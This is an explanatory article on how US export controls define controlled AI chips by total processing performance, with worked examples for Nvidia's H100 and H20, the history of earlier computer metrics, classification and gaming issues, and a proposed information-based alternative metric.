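# Alternatives to Operation Counts for Defining Controlled AI Hardware

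## How US rules count a chip's operations

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and applies these controls for products with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, those products have included chips used to train and run large AI models. BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by how many multiplications and additions a chip could perform each second if all its circuits ran at full speed.

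That count has the advantage that anyone with a datasheet can calculate it. But memory, rather than arithmetic, limits the speed of much AI work, so chips with equal counts can perform very differently, and some newer hardware does not compute with digital multipliers. Engineers, officials and analysts have proposed replacing or supplementing the count with other measures, including information processed per second, memory bandwidth and capacity, throughput on a standard task, energy per output, and thresholds based on what an AI model can do.

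### Classification and what it triggers

BIS keeps a numbered list of controlled products. Before shipping a product, an exporter has to classify it by working out which entry, if any, describes it. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. BIS (2023) rewrote it in October 2023 to cover "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" that reach certain performance values. Its examples include graphics processors (GPUs), neural processors, in-memory processors and custom chips.

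A chip that falls under 3A090 needs a licence for many destinations, including China but not close US partners. Under the 2023 text, BIS applies a presumption of denial to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval to most of the other destinations. A server that contains a 3A090 chip falls under a sister entry, 4A090, and related software and technical know-how are also controlled. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with US technology. Much therefore depends on one performance figure, and BIS conceded in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that chip factories can struggle to verify the figures their customers give them.

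### The formula and the thresholds

The measure in 3A090 is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication whose result the chip adds to a running sum (D = A × B + C), and neural networks consist mostly of these operations. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. A datasheet figure in teraFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or TOPS (the same for whole numbers) therefore already includes the 2, so TPP is that figure multiplied by the bit length. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip reaches 4,800 TPP with 300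 teraFLOPS at 16 bits or 600 TOPS at 8 bits.

The weighting by bit length matters because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Without it, a chip's score would roughly double each time the length was halved.

BIS's formula uses the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so no measurement is needed. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value among them. The rate must be for dense matrices. Many recent chips can skip zeros that occur in a fixed pattern, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled rate that results, but the doubling does not count towards TPP.

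The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes every logic die (a piece of silicon that does the computing) on the chip that uses non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced manufacturing processes. Without a density limit, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under the TPP threshold. The rules combine the two measures as follows.

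| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, under 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside 3A090 whatever its density. Between 1,600 and 2,400, it is outside only if its density is below 3.2. Between 2,400 and 4,800, its density must be below 1.6, which even at the bottom of the range requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the area of the largest single dies now in use. From 4,800 upwards, the chip is covered whatever its density. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, and BIS offers a licence exception for those above it.

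*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists the same numbers for the 2025 rules, and also lists a separate paragraph, 3A090.c, for memory chips sold on their own.

### The H100 and the H20

Two chips from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, show how the arithmetic comes out. The H100, from 2022, still does much of the work in large AI data centres. In its datasheet NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits for the version that goes into large servers. Both figures carry an asterisk for sparsity, so the dense rates are half as high:

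989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The two formats give the same result, as expected when operations are weighted by bit length. The chip's best 64-bit rate, 67 teraFLOPS, would give a TPP of only 4,288, but BIS requires the highest value to be used. The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800, which is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. The think tank IFP describes the chip as exceeding the control thresholds by almost ten times, which is correct for the 1,600 threshold.

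Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay under the October 2023 thresholds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* puts its performance at 148 teraFLOPS at 16 bits and 296 at 8 bits. Multiplying either figure by its bit length gives 2,368 TPP.

If those figures were sparse, the real TPP would be half as high and the chip would be far below the threshold. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reports, from Nvidia's specifications, that the H100 is 6.68 times faster than the H20, which matches 989 divided by 148. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing power, also puts the H20 at about 15% of the H100's compute. Both ratios hold only if the 148 is a dense figure.

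The die area is harder to establish. The H20 uses the same logic die as the H100 and the H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, a page in an online specification database, lists that die at 814 square millimetres. This is not a strong source, but the densities calculated from that area match the 19.4 and 2.9 that TweakTown prints with the wrong units.

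| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit rate (teraFLOPS) | 989.5 | 148 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Result | 3A090.a | below both 3A090 paragraphs |

The H20 falls 32 points (1.3%) short of the 2,400 TPP line and about 9% short of the 3.2 density line. Reaching either line would put it in 3A090.b. With 2,400 TPP on the same die, its density would still be about 2.9, far above the 1.6 threshold that applies from that TPP upward. With its actual TPP on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, its density would reach 3.2. The source for the die area is weak, but any figure above 740 gives the same result. Nvidia built the H20 from a cut-down version of the full-size die. Wccftech reports 41% fewer cores than in the top H100, but the silicon under the missing cores still counts towards the area, which lowers the density.

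Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described the new chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. They also estimated that the H20 would run large language models over 20% faster than the H100, despite having 15% of the operations. This is possible because of how language models run.

### Prefill and decode

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces about a word long, and it runs in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in the user's prompt at once. It loads each of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory and then uses it in a multiplication for every token. A long prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy, so the operation count is a fair guide to speed. Training is similar.

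During decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for every new token. If it is serving a single user, it performs only one multiply-accumulate with each weight it fetches.

A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, so the chip can read all the weights about 48 times a second and generate at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user. Each token needs about 140 billion operations. The H100's arithmetic units could handle about 14,000 tokens per second, so they would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators narrow this gap by serving many users on each pass through the weights, but each user's conversation also takes up memory, which limits how many they can serve at once.

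This accounts for most of the H20's surprising speed, since its memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's. The H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, so a licensing officer who looked only at TPP would have no reason to treat them differently. But the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* reports "materially better" output per chip in decode.

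The same caution applies to estimates of what the controls achieve. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 2025 rules left a 23.6-fold gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one it could export to restricted countries, then the H20. They put the gap at 3.54-fold after the US government agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to approved customers. Both figures are ratios of TPP. They probably describe training and prefill well enough, but the first must be far too large for decode. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the controls do not account for memory size and bandwidth.

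### The data-centre threshold of November 2026

BIS has nevertheless kept TPP and extended its use. A January 2026 rule that eased licensing for some chips (BIS, 2026) still refers to the TPP definition in 3A090, though it pairs a TPP limit with one on memory bandwidth. An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 expanded the count from single chips to whole data centres. Such a rule binds immediately while the agency still collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

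BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent H100s located in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the remote access rule aims to stop such companies from training advanced models on rented US chips.

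According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send 3A090 chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Data centres that share work over a network as a unified whole count together. The requirement also applies when an existing data centre later takes on such customers. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show.

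Aggregate TPP is a plain sum. The instructions for licence applications, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, tell exporters to add up the TPP of each chip. In H100s the new threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

or about 760 chips. That is some 95 servers of eight chips each, and at 700 watts apiece the chips would draw about half a megawatt. It is a small installation by the standards of companies that train leading models.

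About 5,070 H20s would have the same aggregate TPP as 760 H100s. If Patel and colleagues were right about the H20's speed, those H20s would serve language models at roughly eight times the rate of the H100s. The comparison is hypothetical, because the H20 is not a 3A090 chip and the new requirement does not cover it.

### Six devices to test a metric on

The H20 is at least a digital chip that multiplies and adds as the TPP formula requires. Some researchers want a paradigm-neutral metric, one that rates digital, analog, optical and spiking hardware on the same scale. Six devices together show most of the ways TPP, or any alternative to it, could fail.

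- The H100 is the ordinary case, a GPU with fast arithmetic and separate memory stacks beside it. Its operation count is informative for training and prefill and far too generous for decode with few users.

- With the H20 the error runs the other way. Its count is low and its memory is fast, so TPP understates its worth to anyone who mainly wants to run models that already exist.

- Groq, a US company, builds a chip with only on-chip memory. The weights sit in small, very fast memory cells next to the arithmetic units, and decode can run much faster than the operation count would suggest. On the other hand each chip holds so little that a large model has to be spread over a great many of them, which makes a count for one chip hard to interpret.

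- An analog or optical matrix multiplier lets physics do the sums. It stores weights as electrical conductances, or as the settings of optical parts, and the current or light that passes through performs the multiplication and the addition together. The answers contain noise, so a high rate of operations may come with low accuracy, and there is no obvious bit length to put into the formula. Since 3A090 is worded for "digital processing units", one could also argue about whether such a chip belongs there at all.

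- In a spiking chip, artificial neurons send each other brief pulses. When a pulse arrives, the receiving neuron adds a stored weight to its running total, and no multiplication takes place. If a chip performs no multiply-accumulates at all, a literal reading of the formula gives it a TPP of zero, however useful it may be.

- Taalas, a start-up, makes chips with one model hard-wired into them. The weights are part of the circuit, so the chip does not have to fetch them from memory and can run its model very fast, but nobody can use it to train a new model or load a different one. An operation count might overstate such a chip, because it does only one thing, or understate it, because circuits built around fixed weights can be much simpler than general multipliers. Its importance depends mostly on which model is inside.

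## The tests a control metric has to pass

TPP works badly for several of these six devices, but a replacement could easily be worse. A measure might describe AI performance very well and still be useless to a small exporter who has only a datasheet, or to an official who has to check the exporter's answer. The alternatives should therefore be judged against the same requirements. The US government set out most of these requirements in 2006, after an earlier measure for supercomputers had failed.

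### Six criteria

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) sets four requirements for a rating used in computer export control. The rating must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number. The advisory committee of industry and government specialists that developed the formula also drafted the guide. BIS worked with the same committee on the definition of TPP in 2023, which may be why TPP fits the four requirements so well.

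A rating is easy to complete if an exporter can work it out from public documents without running the machine. It is independent of software if identical machines always get identical ratings. According to the guide, better compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) and careful tuning can double a machine's speed on some applications, so a rating that depended on software could double with no change to the hardware. A rating is auditable if an official can check the exporter's figure independently. A single number can be compared with a threshold to get a yes or no answer.

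The list does not include accuracy, although BIS aimed for a reasonable level of it. A measure for AI chips needs to be accurate, so the fifth criterion is that it should track useful AI capability. Chips with higher ratings should be better at training or running AI models, at least roughly, and chips with equal ratings should be about equally good. TPP fails this test for the H100 and the H200 in decode. The sixth criterion is that a measure should resist gaming, so a manufacturer should not be able to lower a product's rating without lowering its usefulness for AI by about as much.

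### The 1991 metric and Gordon Bell's objection

From August 1991 until April 2006, the United States rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second. CTP combined logical operations, whole-number arithmetic and floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractional numbers) into one figure, with adjustments for the length of the numbers.

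Gordon Bell, a computer engineer who was then chief scientist at the manufacturer Stardent, attacked the formula before it took effect. In *If you like pointless exercises*, a 1991 column for the trade weekly Computerworld, he complained that CTP "has no physical significance". No machine could deliver the rate the formula gave, because the formula added up unlike things. A computer that was fast at logical operations on short numbers could get the same rating as one that did 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, so CTP would overrate some machines and underrate others more or less at random.

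Bell thought the measure then in use, processor data rate, was acceptable for anyone who insisted on one number. It nearly matched the peak speed that manufacturers advertised, and an engineer could check it by experiment. But Bell preferred benchmarks, standard programs that are timed to measure a machine's speed. Bell's examples include Linpack, which solves large systems of linear equations. BIS's predecessor could choose one or two such programs depending on whether it wanted to restrict weapons calculations, real-time control or code-breaking.

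This criticism applies only partly to TPP. A chip can come fairly close to its peak rate when it multiplies large matrices, so the count behind TPP corresponds to performance an engineer can observe. But Bell's doubt about using one number for every purpose applies to TPP as much as it did to CTP, because prefill and decode depend on different parts of the chip.

Fifteen years later, the government conceded much of the case in the rule that abolished CTP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) called the measure difficult to calculate and found that it ranked computers poorly. Counting operations on short numbers overstated ordinary machines' performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. CTP also failed the tests of ease and audit, because some calculations required proprietary design details and, according to the guide, even experts with those details had trouble agreeing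 on the right value.

Of CTP's failures, inaccuracy mattered most to BIS. The metric could not properly distinguish a vector supercomputer, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, from a collection of cheap processors anyone could buy. BIS considered the vector machines far more important for national security.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States and Japan proposed a replacement in 2005 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, and the members accepted it unanimously. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is a weighted sum over all the processors in a computer:

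APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. It equals the clock frequency multiplied by the number of such operations per clock cycle. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT).

One of the guide's examples is the Cray XT3, a supercomputer built from ordinary AMD Opteron processors on a special network. Each processor runs at 2.6 gigahertz and completes two operations per cycle:

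2.6 × 2 = 5.2 billion operations per second = 0.0052 teraFLOPS

0.0052 × 0.3 = 0.00156 WT

A machine with 1,024 of these Opterons has an APP of about 1.6 WT, roughly twice the 0.75 WT control line BIS set in 2006. About 481 Opterons would reach that line, but only about 46 of the Cray X1E's vector processors would, because each is faster and gets triple the weight.

The weights in the formula stand for the share of its theoretical peak that each type of machine reached on real work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based them on an analysis of government applications and of results from High Performance Linpack, a version of the benchmark Bell had suggested. So BIS did use benchmarks, but only once and centrally. Exporters only had to look up a peak rate and multiply it by a constant.

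This compromise adds some information about real performance to a rating that anyone can still calculate on paper. TPP has no equivalent constants, so it treats a theoretical operation as worth the same on every architecture. Such constants are crude, however, and become outdated. BIS itself described 0.3 as a rough approximation, and the machines available at the time already varied widely in efficiency.

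APP would be a poor guide to AI hardware. It gives a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic a rating of zero. That makes sense for simulating weapons but not for neural networks, which mostly run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. TPP counts the short operations that BIS removed in 2006 because they inflated the score.

With the 0.3 weight, the H100's 67 teraFLOPS at 64 bits come to about 20 WT. APP still applies to whole computers, and according to one of the comments BIS replied to in 2023, the threshold was 29 WT and would soon rise to 70. An H100 by itself would be below either threshold. The Groq chip, the optical multiplier, the spiking chip and the Taalas chip would probably all score zero.

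The rise from 0.75 to 29 WT in 17 years also shows how quickly any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Bell had proposed asking suppliers for a metric that changed over time.

### The alternatives BIS turned down

According to the 2006 rule, people had been suggesting replacements for CTP since 1999, from counting a computer's processors to formulas that included the bandwidth of its memory or of the connections between its parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose APP and rejected the others, saying that they "raised definitional problems" or needed even more proprietary data than CTP did.

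BIS did not explain which problem belonged to which proposal. Counting processors was probably difficult because it required defining a processor. By 2006 a single chip could hold two complete computing cores, and manufacturers used "processor", "microprocessor" and "core" loosely. APP avoids this problem because it adds up arithmetic operations, and the total is the same whatever the parts are called. The difficulty with bandwidth was probably deciding where in the machine to measure it, and the figures were often not public.

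The objection about proprietary data is much weaker now that makers of AI chips advertise memory bandwidth and BIS itself has relied on it in the January 2026 rule. The definitional objection is harder to dismiss, because a rule would have to state, for example, whether Groq's on-chip memory counts.

The next chance to debate metrics came in October 2022, when BIS issued the first set of AI chip controls. BIS received 43 relevant comments and answered them in October 2023 under 78 topics. Companies mostly asked how to calculate the metric in the rule, and none of the topics was a proposal to control chips by memory bandwidth, delivered throughput or a benchmark.

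One commenter pointed out that the rule did not define "operations", a term it relied on, and that the industry had no consistent definition. BIS agreed and replaced the original product of bit length and TOPS with TPP, which it defined in terms of multiply-accumulates. Another commenter asked why APP and the new measure both applied to some products. BIS answered that APP describes a whole computer, while 3A090 applies to a single chip.

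The comment that came closest to proposing another metric concerned programmable chips, whose circuits the customer configures after purchase. The commenter argued that such a chip has no built-in ability to calculate, so its theoretical performance is a matter of interpretation. The commenter suggested writing a practical manual or borrowing measures from other entries on the control list that already covered programmable devices. BIS replied that its rewritten text solved the problem. It had considered a guide like the one from 2006 but decided it was better to simplify the calculation.

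One of BIS's replies to commenters seems to be a mistake. A commenter had asked for a clearer definition of the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" used in the 2022 test, which is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS answered that it was keeping this parameter. But the revised 3A090 contains only TPP and performance density, and BIS describes no transfer-rate limit where it sets out the new thresholds.

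### Where the criteria conflict

Officials and exporters can operate a rule only if its metric meets the four requirements from 2006, and the rule will achieve little unless the metric also tracks capability and resists gaming. No metric is likely to do well on all six tests, because improving it on one often makes it worse on another.

The requirement that a metric not depend on software or accuracy is the clearest case of a test that is hard to pass. A chip's useful output depends on the programs it runs, so any measure of that output is partly a measure of software. In its 2006 guide, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted that an exporter might need proprietary information to rate programmable chips, and that the rating would probably rest on the manufacturer's experience compiling programs for them. Both concessions break the guide's own requirements. An analog or spiking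 chip would be even harder to rate, because its accuracy matters as well as its speed.

A single number cannot accurately describe a chip that does two kinds of work. A language-model chip, for example, needs at least one figure for prefill and one for decode. Weighting the two figures could combine them into one, but the right weights depend on how the customer intends to use the chip, which the exporter often does not know.

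Ease of reporting also conflicts with ease of auditing. An exporter can copy a peak rate from a brochure in a minute, and an official can confirm just as quickly that the exporter copied it correctly. But the official would need design files or a laboratory to check whether the brochure is right.

### How a chip gets its classification

Officials never review most chips. Exporters do the calculations themselves, which is called self-classification, and are liable if the answer is wrong.

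Calculating TPP from published specifications works well for AI accelerators, whose makers advertise TOPS prominently. Datasheets for server central processors (CPUs), however, usually give the number of cores and the clock speed but no TOPS. Suppose a CPU has 64 cores, each performing 128 8-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle. Its TPP is about 393 at 3 gigahertz and about 524 at a short-term boost speed of 4 gigahertz. Both values are far below 1,600, so the choice of clock speed doesn't change the result here, but it could for a chip near a threshold.

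An exporter who is unsure of a product's classification can submit its technical details to BIS and ask for a formal one, though this is usually optional. For example, in 2023 BIS created a licence exception under which exporters of some less powerful chips notify the agency and wait 25 days before shipping to China. BIS did not require a formal classification first, but advised that having one would help because officials would already know the chip's performance. The review still depends heavily on information from the applicant.

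Neither route protects a chip factory from a dishonest customer. Many chip companies design their products and pay a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make them. Another company may then package them, mounting the finished dies in a case with their memory and connections. According to BIS's January 2025 rule, foundries struggle to check a designer's figures partly because contracts can forbid them to analyse the design file, and partly because performance is hard to judge from such a file anyway.

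BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, or with non-planar transistors, the rule presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The 2025 rule gave three ways to overcome this presumption:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved, or one that meets certain conditions and counts as "authorized". As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains, the designer must also supply a datasheet or other statement that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a limits.

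- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

- A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The foundry calculates the transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results for all the dies in the package.

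BIS chose these quantities because foundries and packagers can check them. A foundry knows which process it is using and can confirm the transistor count with the packager. An earlier warning sign from 2023 applied to products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still reach the 3A090 thresholds.

A transistor count is easier to audit than TPP but is a weaker indicator of AI capability. The H20 and H100 use the same die, with about 80 billion transistors, and both have HBM, so the count doesn't distinguish them. Nvidia is an approved designer and can overcome the presumption for the H20 with its own TPP figure, but an unknown company with an identical chip could not. The presumption would not apply to an optical multiplier made with an older, planar process, however capable it was.

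The presumption also covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI data centres. This became more important in November 2026, when the remote access rule left foundries with fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries where AI chips need a licence, according to BIS. Morrison Foerster says the change concerns designers who are neither approved nor authorized, and that the location of a designer's ultimate parent can matter too. Within days, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) described a threat to the supply of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars.

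Checking designers instead of chips also takes work. Designers in Taiwan and many allied countries have been able to count as authorized without applying to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). That arrangement was to end on 13 April 2026, but BIS (2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly to give itself more time to process applications.

### Four kinds of gaming

The best-known evasions of the AI chip rules were legal. The October 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if the product of its bit length and TOPS was at least 4,800 and its transfer rate to other chips was at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100, met both conditions. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which had the same arithmetic performance as the A100 but slower links to other chips. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

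| Chip | Bit length × TOPS | Link speed (GB/s) | Covered by 2022 test | Covered by 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | no | no |

Nvidia slowed the links on both chips to keep them just outside the original limits. Slower links matter when thousands of chips train a model together, because the chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can arrange the work to reduce that traffic. In October 2023 BIS concluded that some chips outside those limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It removed the link-speed condition, which brought both chips under control. For its next design, the H20, Nvidia restored the full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second and reduced arithmetic performance instead.

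The A800 and H800 suggest that adding parameters makes a rule easier to evade when a chip must exceed every limit to be controlled. Each added limit gives the designer another feature to reduce to avoid control, and the designer will reduce whichever one customers miss least. If exceeding any one limit is enough to trigger control, extra parameters make evasion harder but also catch more harmless products.

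A manufacturer can also ship a product in a slower state and unlock it later. The 2006 guide covers computers whose owners can pay for more speed after delivery. If only the manufacturer or its agent can raise the performance, the Bureau of Industry and Security rates the machine "as-shipped" and recalculates the rating after an upgrade. If the user can switch between modes, the fastest mode counts. The as-shipped rating is reasonable when the manufacturer is honest and keeps control of the unlocking mechanism. But the machine is already abroad by the time of the upgrade, and if a customer finds a way to unlock it without permission, the rating at export will have been too low. For an AI chip, the risk depends largely on whether the maker has disabled circuits permanently or only switched them off in software, which a buyer's datasheet may not show.

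Splitting performance across units is an old way to evade a control metric. Bell observed in 1991 that a customer could buy a supercomputer's worth of power as a set of smaller machines, each below the control threshold. APP was deliberately designed to leave this route open. Under the guide, processors on a specially designed network count together, but computers joined by common networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand do not. A cluster of 256 Ethernet-linked servers with four Opteron cores each has the same peak arithmetic performance as the 1,024-processor Cray XT3, but its APP is that of one server, 0.00624 WT, or 1/256 of the Cray's.

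BIS's reason for this in 2006 was that China was already building such clusters from parts it could get anywhere. The rule would make little sense for AI, since large training clusters also use InfiniBand or Ethernet between their servers. Performance density and the November 2026 data-centre threshold now make splitting less useful. Splitting is also possible at the packaging stage. BIS warned in 2025 that a customer could order dies that look harmless to the foundry and have another company assemble them into a controlled product, so its transistor limit applies to the finished package.

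The remaining method is to choose favourable measuring conditions. A theoretical peak leaves little room for this, mainly in the choice of clock speed and in what the manufacturer claims. Commercial incentives also help BIS, because companies normally want their products to look fast and so are unlikely to advertise a figure that is too low. That incentive is absent when the seller has no customers to impress, as with a shell company that orders chips from a foundry for one hidden buyer.

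Measured performance gives a seller many more choices, including the model, the number of simultaneous users and the quality of the software. BIS estimated in 2006 that tuning could change a machine's speed by a factor of two for some applications. If tuning has a similar effect on AI chips, a chip with nearly twice the permitted performance could pass a test because its maker tuned it badly.

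## Information processed per second

A calculated rating leaves a seller fewer choices than a measured one, so one way to improve on TPP is to keep a rating that exporters can calculate on paper but change what it counts. In *Back to Bits*, Hawkins and Vuduc (2025) of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed counting information. They cite the repeated changes to US export metrics since 1991 as evidence that operation counts lack a principled basis. Their replacement draws on Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. It treats a computation as a channel from input data to results and scores it by how much the results reveal about the data.

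### From entropy to bits per second

Shannon's theory starts with entropy, which measures how uncertain a value is before anyone sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

X is the uncertain value, p(x) is the probability that X equals x, and the sum is over all possible values of X. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An 8-bit number has an entropy of 8 bits if all 256 values are equally likely, and zero if it never varies.

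Mutual information measures how much of the uncertainty about an output Y comes from the input X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term is the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the input. It is zero for a digital adder, because the same two numbers always give the same sum, but noise in an analog circuit makes it positive and lowers the score.

Mutual information depends on the data passing through the hardware. To rate the hardware itself, Hawkins and Vuduc take the highest value that any mix of inputs could produce, which they call the compute-channel capacity:

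C = max I(X;Y), over all input distributions p(x)

A channel's capacity is measured in bits per use. Multiplying it by the number of uses per second gives bits per second. The total rate for independent channels working in parallel is the sum of their rates.

The capacity of an operation without noise is the highest entropy its output can have. Entropy is highest when all possible outputs are equally likely, so the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outputs. Adding two 8-bit integers between 0 and 255 can give any whole number from 0 to 510. Multiplying them gives at most 65,025, but many smaller numbers, such as the primes above 255, never occur. There are 17,578 distinct products, according to Lambert in *A027417*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

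| Operation | Distinct outputs | Capacity (bits per use) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two numbers (yes or no) | 2 | 1 |
| Analog reading with 64 distinguishable levels | 64 | 6 |
| Adding two 8-bit integers | 511 | 9.0 |
| Multiplying two 8-bit integers | 17,578 | 14.1 |

At a billion uses per second, the analog circuit would score 6 billion bits per second and the multiplier 14.1 billion. These are upper limits, and ordinary data usually gives less. For example, if the two numbers in the addition are random and independent, mid-range sums are more common than very small or very large ones, which lowers the mutual information to about 8.7 bits.

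### How close the unit is to TPP

Counting distinct outputs is impractical for wide formats, so Hawkins and Vuduc suggest approximating capacity as the total width of an operation's inputs or of its outputs, whichever is smaller. An 8-bit multiplication takes in 16 bits, and if the chip keeps the full 16-bit product, the approximation gives 16 bits instead of 14.1.

This measure is almost the same as TPP, which counts each multiply-accumulate as twice its bit length. The H100 can perform about 495 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second. Each multiplication takes two 16-bit inputs, so the chip processes 15,832 trillion bits per second, the same number as its TPP. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 2 in the TPP formula does not stand for two inputs. But it lets Hawkins and Vuduc present their unit as a first-principles basis for the measure BIS already uses.

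The two measures differ in some details. TPP uses the bit length of the longer input, so a chip that multiplies 4-bit weights by 16-bit data gets 32 per multiply-accumulate. The information measure adds the two lengths, which gives 20, and then deducts for bit patterns that duplicate each other. The standard 16-bit floating-point format has many patterns that all mean "not a number", and Hawkins and Vuduc calculate that it carries 97.85% of the information its length allows.

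Measuring information per second treats sparsity the same way TPP does, but for a better reason. An entry known in advance to be zero has no entropy, so skipping it does not raise the chip's score. A zero that was not known in advance counts like any other value.

TPP cannot account for noise, whereas mutual information falls as errors increase. If each bit of a result has an independent 5% chance of flipping, about 71% of the capacity remains. However, the formula weights all bits equally, even though errors at that rate in the leading bits would probably ruin a neural network's answers, while the same errors in the last bits might make no difference.

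With the new unit alone, the H100 and the H200 would still get equal ratings, so TPP's largest error on ordinary chips would remain. Hawkins and Vuduc suggest treating memory as another stage of the channel and comparing bits of computation with bits of communication. In single-user decode with 8-bit weights, the H100 fetches 26.8 trillion bits per second from memory and uses each weight once, in a multiplication with 16 bits of input. It therefore performs about 54 trillion bits of computation per second, or 0.3% of the peak. The H200 would reach about 77 trillion. These figures describe decode much better, but most of the improvement comes from including memory bandwidth, which an official could do without information theory.

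### Copying counts as work

Hawkins and Vuduc define communication as computation that leaves the data unchanged. They see this as an advantage because it puts chips and networks on one scale. They do not discuss what this would mean for a control list, but their definitions imply that copying can score higher than multiplying. Copying two 8-bit numbers loses no information, so it scores 16 bits, compared with 14.1 bits for multiplying them.

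A network switch with 64 ports, each carrying 800 gigabits per second, copies 51.2 trillion bits per second. This is far below the H100's peak but about what the H100 achieves in single-user decode, so a rating based on measured work would class the switch as a powerful computer. Copying inside a chip can score far higher. A million 16-bit registers (small storage cells) that each pass on their contents a billion times per second would score 16,000 trillion bits per second, slightly more than the H100's peak, without doing any arithmetic.

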